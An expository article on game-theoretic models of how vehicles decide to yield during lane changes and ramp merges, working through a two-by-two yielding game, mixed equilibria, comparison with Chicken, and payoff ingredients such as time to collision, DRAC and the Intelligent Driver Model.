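# Game-theoretic models of yielding between vehicles in lane changes and merges

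## Why a merge can be modelled as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Traffic researchers apply it to merges and lane changes because a driver entering a lane and a driver already in it may reach the same stretch of road at the same time, so one has to let the other go first. Game-theoretic models describe how each driver decides whether to give way. Engineers use them to make traffic simulations more realistic and to guide autonomous vehicles.

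### The road scene

Suppose a car, the merging vehicle, is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in the acceleration lane of a motorway on-ramp, with 60 metres of the lane left. In the lane it has to enter, a second car, the conflict vehicle, contests the gap. The conflict vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, with its front bumper 15 metres behind the merging vehicle's rear bumper. A third car, the lead vehicle, is 30 metres ahead at 25 metres per second and marks the front of the gap.

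The gap is the free space between the lead vehicle and the conflict vehicle. Its tight part here is the 15 metres between the merging vehicle and the conflict vehicle behind it. The conflict vehicle is closing at a relative speed of 5 metres per second. The time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so the two vehicles would touch in three seconds if the merging vehicle moved across now and both held their speeds. The merging vehicle will also reach the end of the acceleration lane in three seconds.

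Suppose each car is 4.5 metres long. If the conflict vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it draws completely past just as the lane ends, and the merging vehicle can merge behind it. If it brakes at the same rate, it matches the merging vehicle's speed after two and a half seconds with almost nine metres to spare, and the merging vehicle can go ahead of it. Either outcome requires the two drivers to choose compatible actions. If the merging vehicle moves across while the other car accelerates, it risks a crash. If both brake, both drivers lose time and the merging vehicle still has to change lanes before its lane ends.

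A driver on a ramp can postpone merging but cannot abandon it, because the lane ends. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) separates mandatory lane changes, which the driver's route requires, from discretionary ones, which a driver makes because another lane looks better and can easily abandon. In heavy congestion, some merging drivers force their way into a gap that is too small. Traffic on the main road generally has priority, but a main-road driver may still slow down to let a merging car in, or speed up to keep it out.

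### What makes an interaction strong

An interaction is strong when each vehicle's best action depends on the other's, so nobody can predict one without considering the other. Interactions of any kind are uncommon in ordinary driving. In *InterHub*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched four large collections of recorded driving and found interactions between exactly two vehicles in about 3 per cent of scenarios, and among three or more in about 1 per cent.

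Researchers disagree about what counts as an interaction between road users. A common starting point is a definition by Markkula and colleagues, under which road users interact when the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time influences how they behave. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), adopts this definition. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually don't meet it, because both follow the lights and neither influences the other.

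The hard part is measuring how much vehicles influence each other. Distance is easy to measure but can mislead, since two cars may pass within a few metres of each other on either side of a barrier without affecting each other. Jiang and colleagues instead measure the effort needed to avoid a conflict. They extend each vehicle's path at its current speed and look for paths that meet within the next five seconds, with arrival times less than three seconds apart. They then compute the smallest total of braking and acceleration, summed over the vehicles, that would clear the conflict. A larger total means a more intense interaction. They found that the ten best planning programs in a driving competition had lower average scores and failed more often in the more intense scenarios.

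The effort needed to resolve a conflict doesn't show whether anyone reacted to it. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, therefore count an encounter only if at least one vehicle's speed departs clearly from its normal variation. In six datasets, both vehicles changed speed in 91 to 99 per cent of the merges that passed this test. This is good evidence that merging involves both drivers, but it doesn't prove that each was responding to the other, because two cars can change speed at about the same time for separate reasons.

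Another approach measures how much one vehicle's move changes the forecast for the other. Wang and colleagues describe one such measure, log p(B | A) − log p(B), where p(B) is the probability a model assigns to vehicle B's path without information about vehicle A's path, and p(B | A) is the probability given A's path. A value of zero means A's path made no difference to the forecast. *Interactive Car-Following* (2023) applies the same idea to a car and the one in front of it, measuring how much the follower's action probabilities shift when the leader acts. This comes closest to what a game-theoretic model needs, but it measures dependence in only one direction. A following car depends on its leader far more than the leader depends on it, and a strong interaction needs dependence both ways.

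Papers vary in how strictly they use the term "strong interaction". *Enhancing Social Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a type of place, such as a junction without signals. *Quantitative Identification of Strong-Interaction Vehicles in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores how far one vehicle constrains another's behaviour and calls the interaction strong when the score is above 0.2, the cut-off that best separated the behaviour of the two groups in its recordings. This cut-off helps software choose which nearby cars to reason about, but a score above it does not guarantee that the constraint is mutual.

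*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports an experiment that helps show when the order of merging is open. Nine pairs of people sat at linked simulators and drove towards a point where two lanes became one. They controlled only their speed, neither had right of way, and every trial began on a collision course. In ten of the eleven starting conditions, the cars differed in speed, position or both. In five of those ten, the same driver went first in every trial that did not end in a crash. In the one condition where neither car had an advantage, the order split almost evenly and the typical pair took longest to get off the collision course. Five of the 90 trials in that condition ended in a crash, more than in any other.

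So in many merges, the starting positions and speeds determine who goes first, without any negotiation. The experiment used a simplified top-down simulation in which participants lost twenty seconds if they crashed, and real drivers presumably take fewer risks. Still, the results suggest that a game model is most useful when neither vehicle starts with a clear advantage.

### Predicting first and planning afterwards

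According to *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018), most driving software in the research literature works in two stages. One module predicts where the other cars will go, and a second plans a path around those predictions, as if the cars were obstacles whose motion nothing could alter.

On the ramp, the first module predicts that the conflict vehicle will hold 25 metres per second. The second finds that any immediate merge would put that car close behind the merging vehicle within three seconds, so it brakes the merging vehicle. Braking increases the speed difference to the next car on the main road, so merging looks riskier in the next forecast. The merging vehicle may end up stationary at the end of the ramp, a failure that roboticists call the frozen robot. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous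 Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) points out that an overcautious controller of this kind gives way even to drivers who are trying to give way to it.

The forecast left out the possibility that the conflict vehicle would slow down if the merging vehicle started to move across. The merging vehicle's own move affects the behaviour it is trying to predict, so a single forecast made before the software chooses a move cannot be right for every move it might choose.

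The opposite mistake is to assume that the other driver will adapt to whatever the software plans. Fisac and colleagues found that planners built on this assumption can become too aggressive, because they treat the human as someone who only responds and never tries to influence the software.

Simulations reproduce both failures. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a planner that overestimated risk completed 37.5 per cent of its merges between adjacent lanes, compared with 75 per cent for the paper's proposed method. Three other planners accounted for their own intended moves when predicting what the other car would do, but their predictions were too optimistic, and they collided in 15 to 25 per cent of runs. A planner therefore needs an accurate model of how the other driver responds, as well as a forecast that depends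 on its own plan.

Cautiously assuming that the main-road driver will not cooperate does not always slow the merge. In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022), a planner that assumed an uncooperative driver merged sooner than one that assumed a cooperative driver, because it accelerated into the space ahead of the other car instead of waiting for it to yield. The planner that ignored the driver's behaviour took longest to merge on average.

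### Rules that decide from one driver's side

Older lane-change models avoid this circularity by leaving out the other driver's choice. In a gap-acceptance model, the merging driver has a critical gap, the smallest gap that driver will enter. If the critical gap behind is 20 metres, the driver on the ramp rejects a 15-metre gap, and the model leaves out the possibility that the conflict vehicle would have widened it to 25. Later versions let the critical gap vary at random from driver to driver, which makes the traffic more realistic, but they still model only the merging driver's decision.

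MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane change") uses a car-following model, a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car ahead, to calculate how a lane change would affect the acceleration of the driver making it and of nearby drivers. The change must pass a safety check and bring enough benefit. A politeness factor sets how much the other drivers' gains and losses count. When it is zero, the driver changing lanes ignores them.

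MOBIL takes the conflict vehicle's losses into account but gives that vehicle no decision to make. The formula sets how hard the vehicle brakes and never lets it accelerate to close the gap. Kang and Rakha object to one-sided models for this reason. They argue that real drivers sometimes refuse to let another car in, though they concede that such competition is rare.

That concession explains why simple rules are still used. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, report that popular simulators still typically rely on simple rules or replayed recordings. They judge that rules such as MOBIL capture important features of traffic as a whole but poorly reproduce how much individual drivers vary and adapt. That may be good enough for studying average flow on a long road, but it is a serious gap for an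 autonomous vehicle with 60 metres of ramp left, because its merge depends on how the driver alongside behaves.

### The vocabulary of games

A game has players, actions and payoffs. Here the players are the two drivers, or the software in place of a driver, although papers usually refer to the vehicles as the players. In the simplest version, each player has two actions, to yield or not to yield. For the merging vehicle, yielding means waiting and not yielding means merging now. Some models allow more actions, such as Kang and Rakha's, in which the merging vehicle can merge, wait for the conflict vehicle to pass, or overtake it and use the gap in front. A strategy is a rule for choosing among the actions, and it may assign a probability to each.

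A payoff is a number that says how good an outcome is for one player, usually combining safety, time and comfort. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, offer a small example. Vehicle A can yield or accelerate, vehicle B can merge early or late, and A's payoffs are these:

| | B merges early | B merges late |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2 | 5 |
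| A accelerates | 1 | 3 |

With these numbers, A should yield whatever B does, because 2 is greater than 1 and 5 is greater than 3. Yielding is then a dominant strategy, and A does not need to predict B's action. Lin and Tian say that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic. If the 3 were a 6, A would do better to yield to an early merge and accelerate ahead of a late one. If B's best action also depends on what A does, the interaction is strong.

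A's best action now depends on what B is likely to do. The expected payoff of each action is the average of its two possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. With the altered number, and a 70 per cent chance that B merges early, yielding has an expected payoff for A of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, and accelerating 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, so A should yield. If A's payoffs stay the same but it estimates the chance of an early merge at only 20 per cent, the figures become 4.4 and 5.0, and A should accelerate.

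B is making the same kind of estimate about A, and the standard way to handle this mutual dependence is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. Let U₁ be A's payoff and U₂ be B's. The pair (a, b) is an equilibrium when U₁(a, b) ≥ U₁(x, b) for every strategy x open to A, and U₂(a, b) ≥ U₂(a, y) for every strategy y open to B. On the ramp, "the merging vehicle goes and the conflict vehicle yields" will often be an equilibrium, and so will "the merging vehicle waits and the conflict vehicle goes", so the definition alone does not determine which vehicle goes first.

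Most of these games are non-cooperative, which means that the players cannot make a binding agreement. The players need not be hostile. A driver who slows down to let another car in is still playing a non-cooperative game, because no agreement required the driver to do so. In a cooperative game, the vehicles can coordinate, for instance by exchanging messages, and can pursue a shared result. Drivers who have only each other's movements to go by cannot do this, so *Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a non-cooperative game for intense encounters between a main-road vehicle and a ramp vehicle.

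## The two-by-two yielding game and its probabilities

### Kita's merging game

Ji and Levinson (2020), in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, credit Hideyuki Kita, a Japanese transport researcher, with bringing game theory to lane changes. Many earlier studies of merging considered only one side of the interaction. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, pointed out that main-road drivers often make room for a car on the ramp. He therefore modelled the two drivers as players in a non-cooperative, non-zero-sum game and applied the model to videotaped merges. In a non-zero-sum game, one driver's gain need not be the other's loss, since both can lose, as in a crash.

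Each driver can yield or not, but in Kita's model the main-road driver yields by moving to the next lane. Many later models replace the lane change with braking. Ji and Levinson let the main-road driver either yield or accelerate to block the gap. Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, had to infer the choice from recorded trajectories. They count a main-road driver as yielding if the car is slowing by at least 0.25 metres per second squared when the merging car's rear bumper passes its front bumper. This threshold cannot distinguish courteous drivers from those who had to brake. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) returned to Kita's version, in which the conflict vehicle can either yield or change lane. In what follows, the conflict vehicle yields if its driver does anything that lets the merging vehicle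 go first.

Kita tied the payoffs to time to collision, so merging just ahead of a fast-closing car has a lower payoff than merging ahead of a distant one. According to Arbis and Dixit, Kita also used the time left before the acceleration lane ends. Kita's project report, *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* (1998), describes an extension that gives when and where drivers merge or move over along the whole merging section.

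Kita made the game easy to solve by assuming that both vehicles hold a constant speed and that each driver knows the other's payoffs. Traffic papers often call the second assumption "perfect information", but game theorists call it "complete information" and use "perfect information" for games such as chess, in which players see every earlier move.

The payoffs depend on a time to collision that assumes constant speeds, but the decision they should explain changes those speeds. In the ramp example, the time to collision is three seconds if both cars hold their speeds. It falls to 2.1 seconds if the conflict driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and the cars never touch if that driver brakes at the same rate. Arbis and Dixit had a related problem with the time left on the ramp. In a large share of their recorded encounters, the merging car was slowing so much that it would have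 stopped before the lane ended, which made the remaining time infinite, so they used the remaining distance instead.

Complete information is harder to defend, because a driver on the ramp can judge the other car's speed and distance but not whether its driver is in a hurry or has noticed the merging car. Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023) assume complete information in *Pricing lane changes*, as Kita did, but acknowledge that this may limit where their model applies. Kita dropped the assumption in a later model of roundabouts, published with Tanimoto (2000) in *ドライバーの交通ルール認識と危険回避行動の推移に関するモデル分析*. In that model, drivers do not all understand the priority rule in the same way, and nobody can be sure which kind of driver is approaching.

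Wang, Wang and He (2026) still use the basic design, modeling mandatory merging as a non-cooperative game between one main-road driver and one ramp driver.

### One encounter in numbers

The table below gives illustrative payoffs for the encounter on the ramp. Each cell lists the merging vehicle's payoff first and the conflict vehicle's second.

| | Conflict vehicle yields | Conflict vehicle does not yield |
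|---|---|---|
| Merging vehicle yields | −1, −1 | 0, 2 |
| Merging vehicle does not yield | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |

A vehicle that goes second in an orderly way, with a small delay, gets a payoff of 0. Going first is worth 3 to the merging vehicle, whose lane is ending, and 2 to the conflict vehicle. If both yield, each gets −1 because both lose time and the order is still unsettled. The payoff of −10 represents a collision or the violent braking and swerving needed to avoid one. The units are arbitrary, so doubling every payoff would not change the probabilities below.

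In a pure equilibrium, each player picks one action with certainty and neither would gain by switching alone. Pure equilibria can be found by checking each cell. If the merging vehicle goes and the conflict vehicle yields, the merging vehicle would drop from 3 to −1 by also yielding, and the conflict vehicle would drop from 0 to −10 by not yielding, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse is also an equilibrium, because the merging vehicle would drop from 0 to −10 by going, and the conflict vehicle would drop from 2 to −1 by yielding.

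The other two cells are not equilibria. If neither driver yields, either could raise their payoff from −10 to 0 by yielding, and if both yield, either would do better by going.

Both pure equilibria are safe because one driver goes and the other yields, but the payoff table doesn't determine which driver yields. If each driver acts on the equilibrium they prefer, both go and each gets −10. If each acts on the equilibrium the other prefers, both wait.

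### The mixed equilibrium

In a third equilibrium, each driver's choice is uncertain. *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps* (Kita, 1997), an earlier conference version of the 1999 paper, describes the merging game as one with mixed strategies. Let p be the probability that the merging vehicle yields and q the probability that the conflict vehicle yields.

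If the merging vehicle goes, it gets 3 when the conflict vehicle yields and −10 when it does not, an expected payoff of 3q − 10(1 − q), or 13q − 10. If it yields, it gets −1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which comes to −q. A merging driver who expected more from one action than from the other would always choose the better one. Both actions can therefore have a positive probability only if they pay the same:

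13q − 10 = −q, so q = 10/14 = 5/7, or about 0.71.

The same reasoning applies to the conflict vehicle, which expects 2p − 10(1 − p), or 12p − 10, from holding its place and −p from yielding:

12p − 10 = −p, so p = 10/13, or about 0.77.

If the two drivers choose independently, the probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities of the two actions.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
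|---|---|---|
| Neither yields | 3/13 × 2/7 | 0.066 |
| Merging vehicle goes first | 3/13 × 5/7 | 0.165 |
| Conflict vehicle goes first | 10/13 × 2/7 | 0.220 |
| Both yield | 10/13 × 5/7 | 0.549 |

These products assume that the two drivers choose independently. If both react to a shared cue, such as a flash of headlights, the two bad outcomes can be rarer than calculated.

Weighting the merging vehicle's four payoffs by these probabilities gives an expected payoff of 0.066 × (−10) + 0.165 × 3 + 0.220 × 0 + 0.549 × (−1) = −0.71. The conflict vehicle's is −0.77. Both drivers are worse off than in either pure equilibrium, where even the driver who goes second gets 0.

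However, neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone. If the merging driver always yields while the conflict driver continues to yield five times in seven, both usually wait, and the merging driver's payoff is still −0.71. Yielding gives a payoff of 0 only if the other driver has worked out that it is safe to go.

It therefore matters in which cases a modeller uses the mixed equilibrium. In Ji and Levinson's model, a driver who has a dominant strategy follows it, and any other driver uses the mixed probabilities. Neither vehicle has a dominant strategy in the table above, so the rule gives the mixed equilibrium, which is the worst of the three equilibria for both drivers.

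The mixed equilibrium is also unstable. Suppose the merging driver puts the chance that the conflict vehicle will yield at 0.75 instead of 0.71. Going now has an expected payoff of −0.25 and waiting one of −0.75, so the driver goes. The conflict driver, seeing this, does best to yield, which is a pure equilibrium. If the estimate is 0.70 instead, the merging driver waits and the conflict driver goes. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises the classical Nash game for leaving out this process, in which players repeatedly adjust to each other until they reach equilibrium. The criticism applies most strongly to the mixed equilibrium, because this kind of adjustment leads away from it. At best, the mixed equilibrium describes the moment before either driver has revealed an intention, and it poorly predicts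 how a long encounter ends.

### Why each probability depends on the other driver's payoffs

The two equations have an odd feature. The merging vehicle's payoffs determine q, the conflict vehicle's probability, and the conflict vehicle's payoffs determine p. A general formula makes this plain. Keep the payoff for going second at 0, and let C be the loss when neither yields, D the loss when both do, and Gₘ and G꜀ the gains that the merging vehicle and the conflict vehicle make by going first. Then

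q = C / (C + Gₘ + D) and p = C / (C + G꜀ + D).

The formula holds when C, D and both gains are positive. The next table compares the running example with two altered versions.

| | Running example | Merging vehicle's gain raised to 6 | Crash loss raised to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, merging vehicle yields | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| q, conflict vehicle yields | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Neither yields | 0.066 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
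| Merging vehicle goes first | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.028 |
| Conflict vehicle goes first | 0.220 | 0.317 | 0.037 |
| Both yield | 0.549 | 0.452 | 0.934 |
| Expected payoffs | −0.71, −0.77 | −0.59, −0.77 | −0.96, −0.97 |

Doubling the merging vehicle's gain from 3 to 6 leaves its own probability of yielding unchanged but lowers the conflict vehicle's from 0.71 to 0.59, so the merging vehicle goes first less often. The merging driver mixes between merging and waiting only when both have the same expected payoff. If the conflict driver kept yielding five times in seven, merging would have an expected payoff of 1.43 against −0.71 for waiting, and the merging driver would always merge. The expected payoffs are equal again only when the conflict vehicle yields less often.

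In the mixed equilibrium, a driver's probability of yielding depends only on the other driver's payoffs. The calculation is correct, but the result is hard to believe as a description of drivers, since someone who badly needs to merge presumably pushes harder. In models where drivers make mistakes, such as the quantal response equilibrium that Arbis and Dixit use, a driver's own payoffs also affect the probability.

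Raising the crash loss from 10 to 100 for both drivers cuts the chance that neither yields from about one in fifteen to about one in nine hundred, but it also raises the share of encounters in which both hesitate to 93 per cent. The drivers' expected payoffs fall even though crashes are rarer, and nearly all of the loss now comes from waiting.

As the loss grows, the chance that neither vehicle yields keeps falling and the chance that both yield keeps rising. When the loss is about 3,500, the chance that neither yields is about one in a million, and both yield in 99.8 per cent of encounters. The loss from a real crash is far more than 3,500 times the loss from a moment's hesitation, yet vehicles on real ramps do not usually wait for each other. One way to resolve this is to treat the cell in which neither yields as a mixture of many near misses, in which somebody brakes at the last moment,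 and very few collisions, so that the average loss is modest. Another is to conclude that drivers facing serious danger do not play the mixed equilibrium but settle the order some other way.

The crossed dependence also matters for policy. Ji and colleagues propose charging drivers for aggressive lane changes and paying the drivers who yield to them. In their simulation of heavy traffic, charges and payments set separately for each pair of drivers reduced lane changes by 26.5 per cent. In the running example, paying the conflict driver 1 for yielding holds the merging vehicle back, raising p from 0.77 to 0.85. A charge of 2 for merging instead leaves p at 0.77 and raises q from 0.71 to 0.86, so the merging vehicle goes first slightly more often. A charge deters merging only above 4, when waiting becomes the merging vehicle's dominant strategy.

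### What a mixed probability can mean

The formulas leave open what it means to say that a vehicle yields with probability 0.77.

Taken literally, the equilibrium probabilities mean that each driver chooses at random. Simulation software does this. At every time step, the controller that Ji and colleagues built solves the game for each pair of nearby vehicles and draws two random numbers to pick their actions. The simulated traffic then varies in a realistic-looking way. Few human drivers can be doing anything similar, and it's not obvious why they would. At the equilibrium, both actions have the same expected payoff, so a driver gains nothing by mixing them in the right proportion. That proportion matters only because it keeps the other driver indifferent, which no driver has a reason to care about.

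The probability can also describe a population. Suppose that ten of every thirteen merging drivers always wait and the other three always go. No individual randomises, but a conflict driver who meets a stranger faces the same odds as before. Kita and Tanimoto's roundabout model similarly has two kinds of driver, with different beliefs about who has priority, and each driver revises an estimate of the proportions after meeting other cars. Under this interpretation, the probability is a frequency that researchers can measure in recorded traffic, and the same driver should behave in much the same way from day to day.

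Arbis and Dixit interpret the probabilities as beliefs. In their model, the probabilities are the ramp driver's belief that the main-road driver will give way and the main-road driver's belief that the ramp driver will merge. On this reading, the conflict driver may already have decided, and the 0.71 measures the merging driver's uncertainty about that decision. A Nash equilibrium also requires the belief to be correct, which is a strong requirement. Lin and Tian come close to this reading when they recommend that an autonomous vehicle without a communication link use defensive mixed strategies, with a probabilistic model of how the human driver will react.

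Interpreting q as a belief is the most useful approach for an autonomous vehicle, because the software can revise the belief as the other car moves. This interpretation also weakens the case for the equilibrium, since the software's uncertainty about one particular driver need not equal 5/7. If the evidence puts q at 0.9, merging has an expected payoff of 1.7 and waiting has one of −0.9, so the vehicle should merge rather than randomise.

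If 71 per cent of the conflict vehicles in a set of recordings yield, the drivers may be randomising, they may differ from one another, or the recordings may omit whatever led each driver to yield or not. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than counting outcomes. It requires watching the same people face the same situation many times, which a driving simulator allows and roadside cameras generally don't.

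### Finding the equilibria of larger games

Checking four cells and solving two equations is enough to find the equilibria of a two-by-two game. When the vehicles have more actions, such as merging, waiting and overtaking, programmers need a general method. Huang and colleagues use one that turns the search for an equilibrium into an optimisation problem.

Let x be the list of probabilities with which the merging vehicle chooses its actions and y the corresponding list for the conflict vehicle. Let A and B be the tables of the merging vehicle's and the conflict vehicle's payoffs. The expected payoffs are then xAyᵀ and xByᵀ, where ᵀ turns a row of numbers into a column so that the multiplication works. The method adds two more unknowns, v and w, which stand for the payoffs the two vehicles get at the equilibrium. The problem is to

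maximise (xAyᵀ − v) + (xByᵀ − w)

subject to these conditions:

- no action of the merging vehicle pays more than v against y
- no action of the conflict vehicle pays more than w against x
- the probabilities in each list are at least zero and add up to one.

The objective multiplies probabilities together, which makes this a quadratic programme. The conditions involve no such products.

The value cannot exceed zero. A vehicle's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions. Under the conditions, no action has a payoff above v, so the average cannot exceed v and the first bracket is never positive. The same holds for the second bracket. Both brackets equal zero only when every action a vehicle uses has the same payoff as its best action. Neither vehicle can then gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players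 and actions has at least one equilibrium, so the maximum is always exactly zero.

In the running example, suppose each vehicle yields half the time. The merging vehicle's payoff is −3.5 for going and −0.5 for yielding, so v must be at least −0.5. Its average payoff is −2, and with v = −0.5 the first bracket is −1.5. The conflict vehicle's payoff is −4 for going and −0.5 for yielding, which makes the second bracket −1.75. The total, −3.25, measures how much the two vehicles together lose by not choosing their best actions. Because it is below zero, this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. At p = 10/13 and q = 5/7, with v = −5/7 and w = −10/13, the total is zero. Programmers can use the total to check a solver, since one that stops at any value below zero has not found an equilibrium.

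The total is also zero at both pure equilibria, where v and w are 3 and 0, or 0 and 2. All three solutions are therefore equally good by the programme's standard, and the solver returns whichever one it reaches. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which Ji and colleagues use, has the same limitation. It moves from corner to corner of a geometric region built from the two vehicles' best replies and always reaches an equilibrium, but which one can depend on where it starts. Engineers using the same table could therefore find different, equally correct equilibria, in which the conflict vehicle yields always, never or 71 per cent of the time.

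The definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one to choose, so a planner needs another rule. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* reports that some merging planners look for an equilibrium that is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the running example, this excludes the mixed equilibrium but keeps both pure ones. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023) chooses the equilibrium with the lowest total cost to the vehicles. Here that would send the merging vehicle first, because the payoffs then add up to 3 + 0 rather than 0 + 2, and a higher total payoff means a lower total cost.

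A rule like this gives the software a definite plan, but its prediction of what the other driver will do holds only if that driver follows the same rule. A person in the conflict vehicle has not added up the payoffs and may well be aiming for the equilibrium worth 2.

### How the yielding game differs from Chicken

The merging game has much the same structure as Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst result comes when neither does. Both games have two pure equilibria, in each of which one driver gives way, and a mixed equilibrium that carries some risk of a crash. Chicken also gives each driver a reason to commit first and visibly, because the other's best response is then to yield.

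Chicken and the running example rank the middle payoffs differently. In Chicken, a driver would rather both swerve than swerve alone, because neither is embarrassed if both do. In the running example, a vehicle that yields gets 0 if the other goes and −1 if both yield, because the order is settled only when one of them goes.

Changing each vehicle's both-yield payoff from −1 to 1 turns the table into a game of Chicken. The probabilities of yielding rise to p = 10/11 and q = 5/6, and the chance that neither yields falls to 0.015. The expected payoffs become 0.83 for the merging vehicle and 0.91 for the conflict vehicle. Both vehicles now do better in the mixed equilibrium than by conceding, the opposite of the result for the original table. Using Chicken's payoffs to model a ramp merge therefore makes refusing to yield look more attractive than it is.

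Ji and colleagues give an example for dense traffic that is very nearly Chicken. If the merging vehicle changes lane, it gets 10 and the conflict vehicle gets 5 when the conflict vehicle yields, and each gets 2 when it does not. If the merging vehicle waits, it gets 6 either way, and the conflict vehicle gets 6 by yielding and 10 by not yielding. They mark the cell with 2 each as the equilibrium and describe the drivers as trapped in a result that is bad for both. That cell is not an equilibrium, because a merging driver facing a driver who will not yield gets 6 by waiting and only 2 by changing lane. The pure equilibria are the two cells in which exactly one vehicle gives way, and in the mixed equilibrium neither gives way in two out of seven encounters.

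Mutual refusal is the equilibrium of a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Drivers in that game need an added incentive to cooperate, which a toll might provide. In Chicken or the yielding game, each driver already prefers to give way once it is clear that the other will not, so the drivers mainly need to agree on who goes first.

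The game that a merge resembles can change within seconds. With 200 metres of acceleration lane left, the merging vehicle loses very little if both drivers briefly hold back, and the payoff table may look like Chicken. With 60 metres left, the same hesitation uses up much of the distance the vehicle has left to match the main road's speed.

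## Turning speeds and gaps into payoffs

The payoffs in the running example are invented numbers. A working model has to calculate them from the cars' positions and speeds, and recalculate them as the traffic changes. Most models do this in much the same way. A programmer first gives each action a motion, for example braking at 2 metres per second squared for yielding. For each of the four pairs of actions, the software then projects both cars forward for a short time and measures the result, such as the distance between them and the speed each has reached. A vehicle's payoff is a weighted sum of these measurements:

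U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement, and each w is the weight given to it. The two vehicles often have different measurements and weights, because the merging driver is running out of road and the conflict driver isn't. Ji and Levinson treat the sum as a trade-off between the time a driver saves and the fear of a crash. Researchers measure both in widely different ways.

### The ingredients

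The predicted distance between the cars is the simplest measure of safety, but it ignores whether they are still closing. Time to collision includes the closing speed. A third measure is the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, or DRAC, the constant braking with which the following car would just match the speed of the car ahead before touching it. If v_F is the follower's speed, v_L the leader's and s the distance between them, then

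DRAC = (v_F − v_L)² / 2s when v_F > v_L, and zero otherwise.

In the ramp example, the conflict vehicle is closing at 5 metres per second from 15 metres away, so its DRAC is 25/30, or 0.83 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* omits the 2 from the formula's denominator, which doubles the result. This is harmless if the weight is fitted and used with the same formula, but not if a weight fitted with one formula is used with the other.

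Other models ask how hard a typical driver would brake, which is usually more than the minimum. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, gives the acceleration as

a_IDM = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the driver's preferred speed on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s* consists of a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T and an allowance for closing speed. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* sets s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.6 seconds, a = 0.73 and b = 1.67 metres per second squared, and v₀ = 33.33 metres per second.

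With those values, the conflict vehicle behind the lead vehicle has an acceleration of −0.03 metres per second squared, so it barely slows. If the merging vehicle moves across 15 metres ahead of it, the desired gap jumps from 42 to 99 metres and the formula gives −31 metres per second squared, about three times as hard as a car can brake. The DRAC for the same moment is 0.83. The formula gives too much braking because it treats a gap much shorter than the desired one as an emergency, while real drivers tolerate a short gap for a while after a merge. A programmer who uses the formula directly in a payoff therefore has to cap the braking, and the cap then largely determines the payoff. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* uses a version adapted to merging. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar,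 2025) cites evidence that the standard formula also misses how people change their driving near an autonomous vehicle.

The next table compares common payoff components. Unless stated otherwise, the values assume that the merging vehicle moves over immediately at 20 metres per second and the conflict vehicle stays at 25 metres per second.

| Ingredient | Value on the ramp | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
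| Predicted distance after one second | 10 m | Ignores closing speed |
| Time to collision | 3 s | Infinite for two cars a metre apart at equal speeds |
| DRAC | 0.83 m/s² | Zero for the same two cars |
| Intelligent Driver Model acceleration | −31 m/s² | Overreacts to a car that cuts in |
| Time left on the ramp | 3 s | Applies only to the merging vehicle |
| Speed change | −5 m/s for the conflict vehicle to match speeds | Carries no information about danger |
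| Comfort, as size of acceleration | 2 m/s² if the conflict vehicle brakes at that rate | Counts against braking that prevents a crash |

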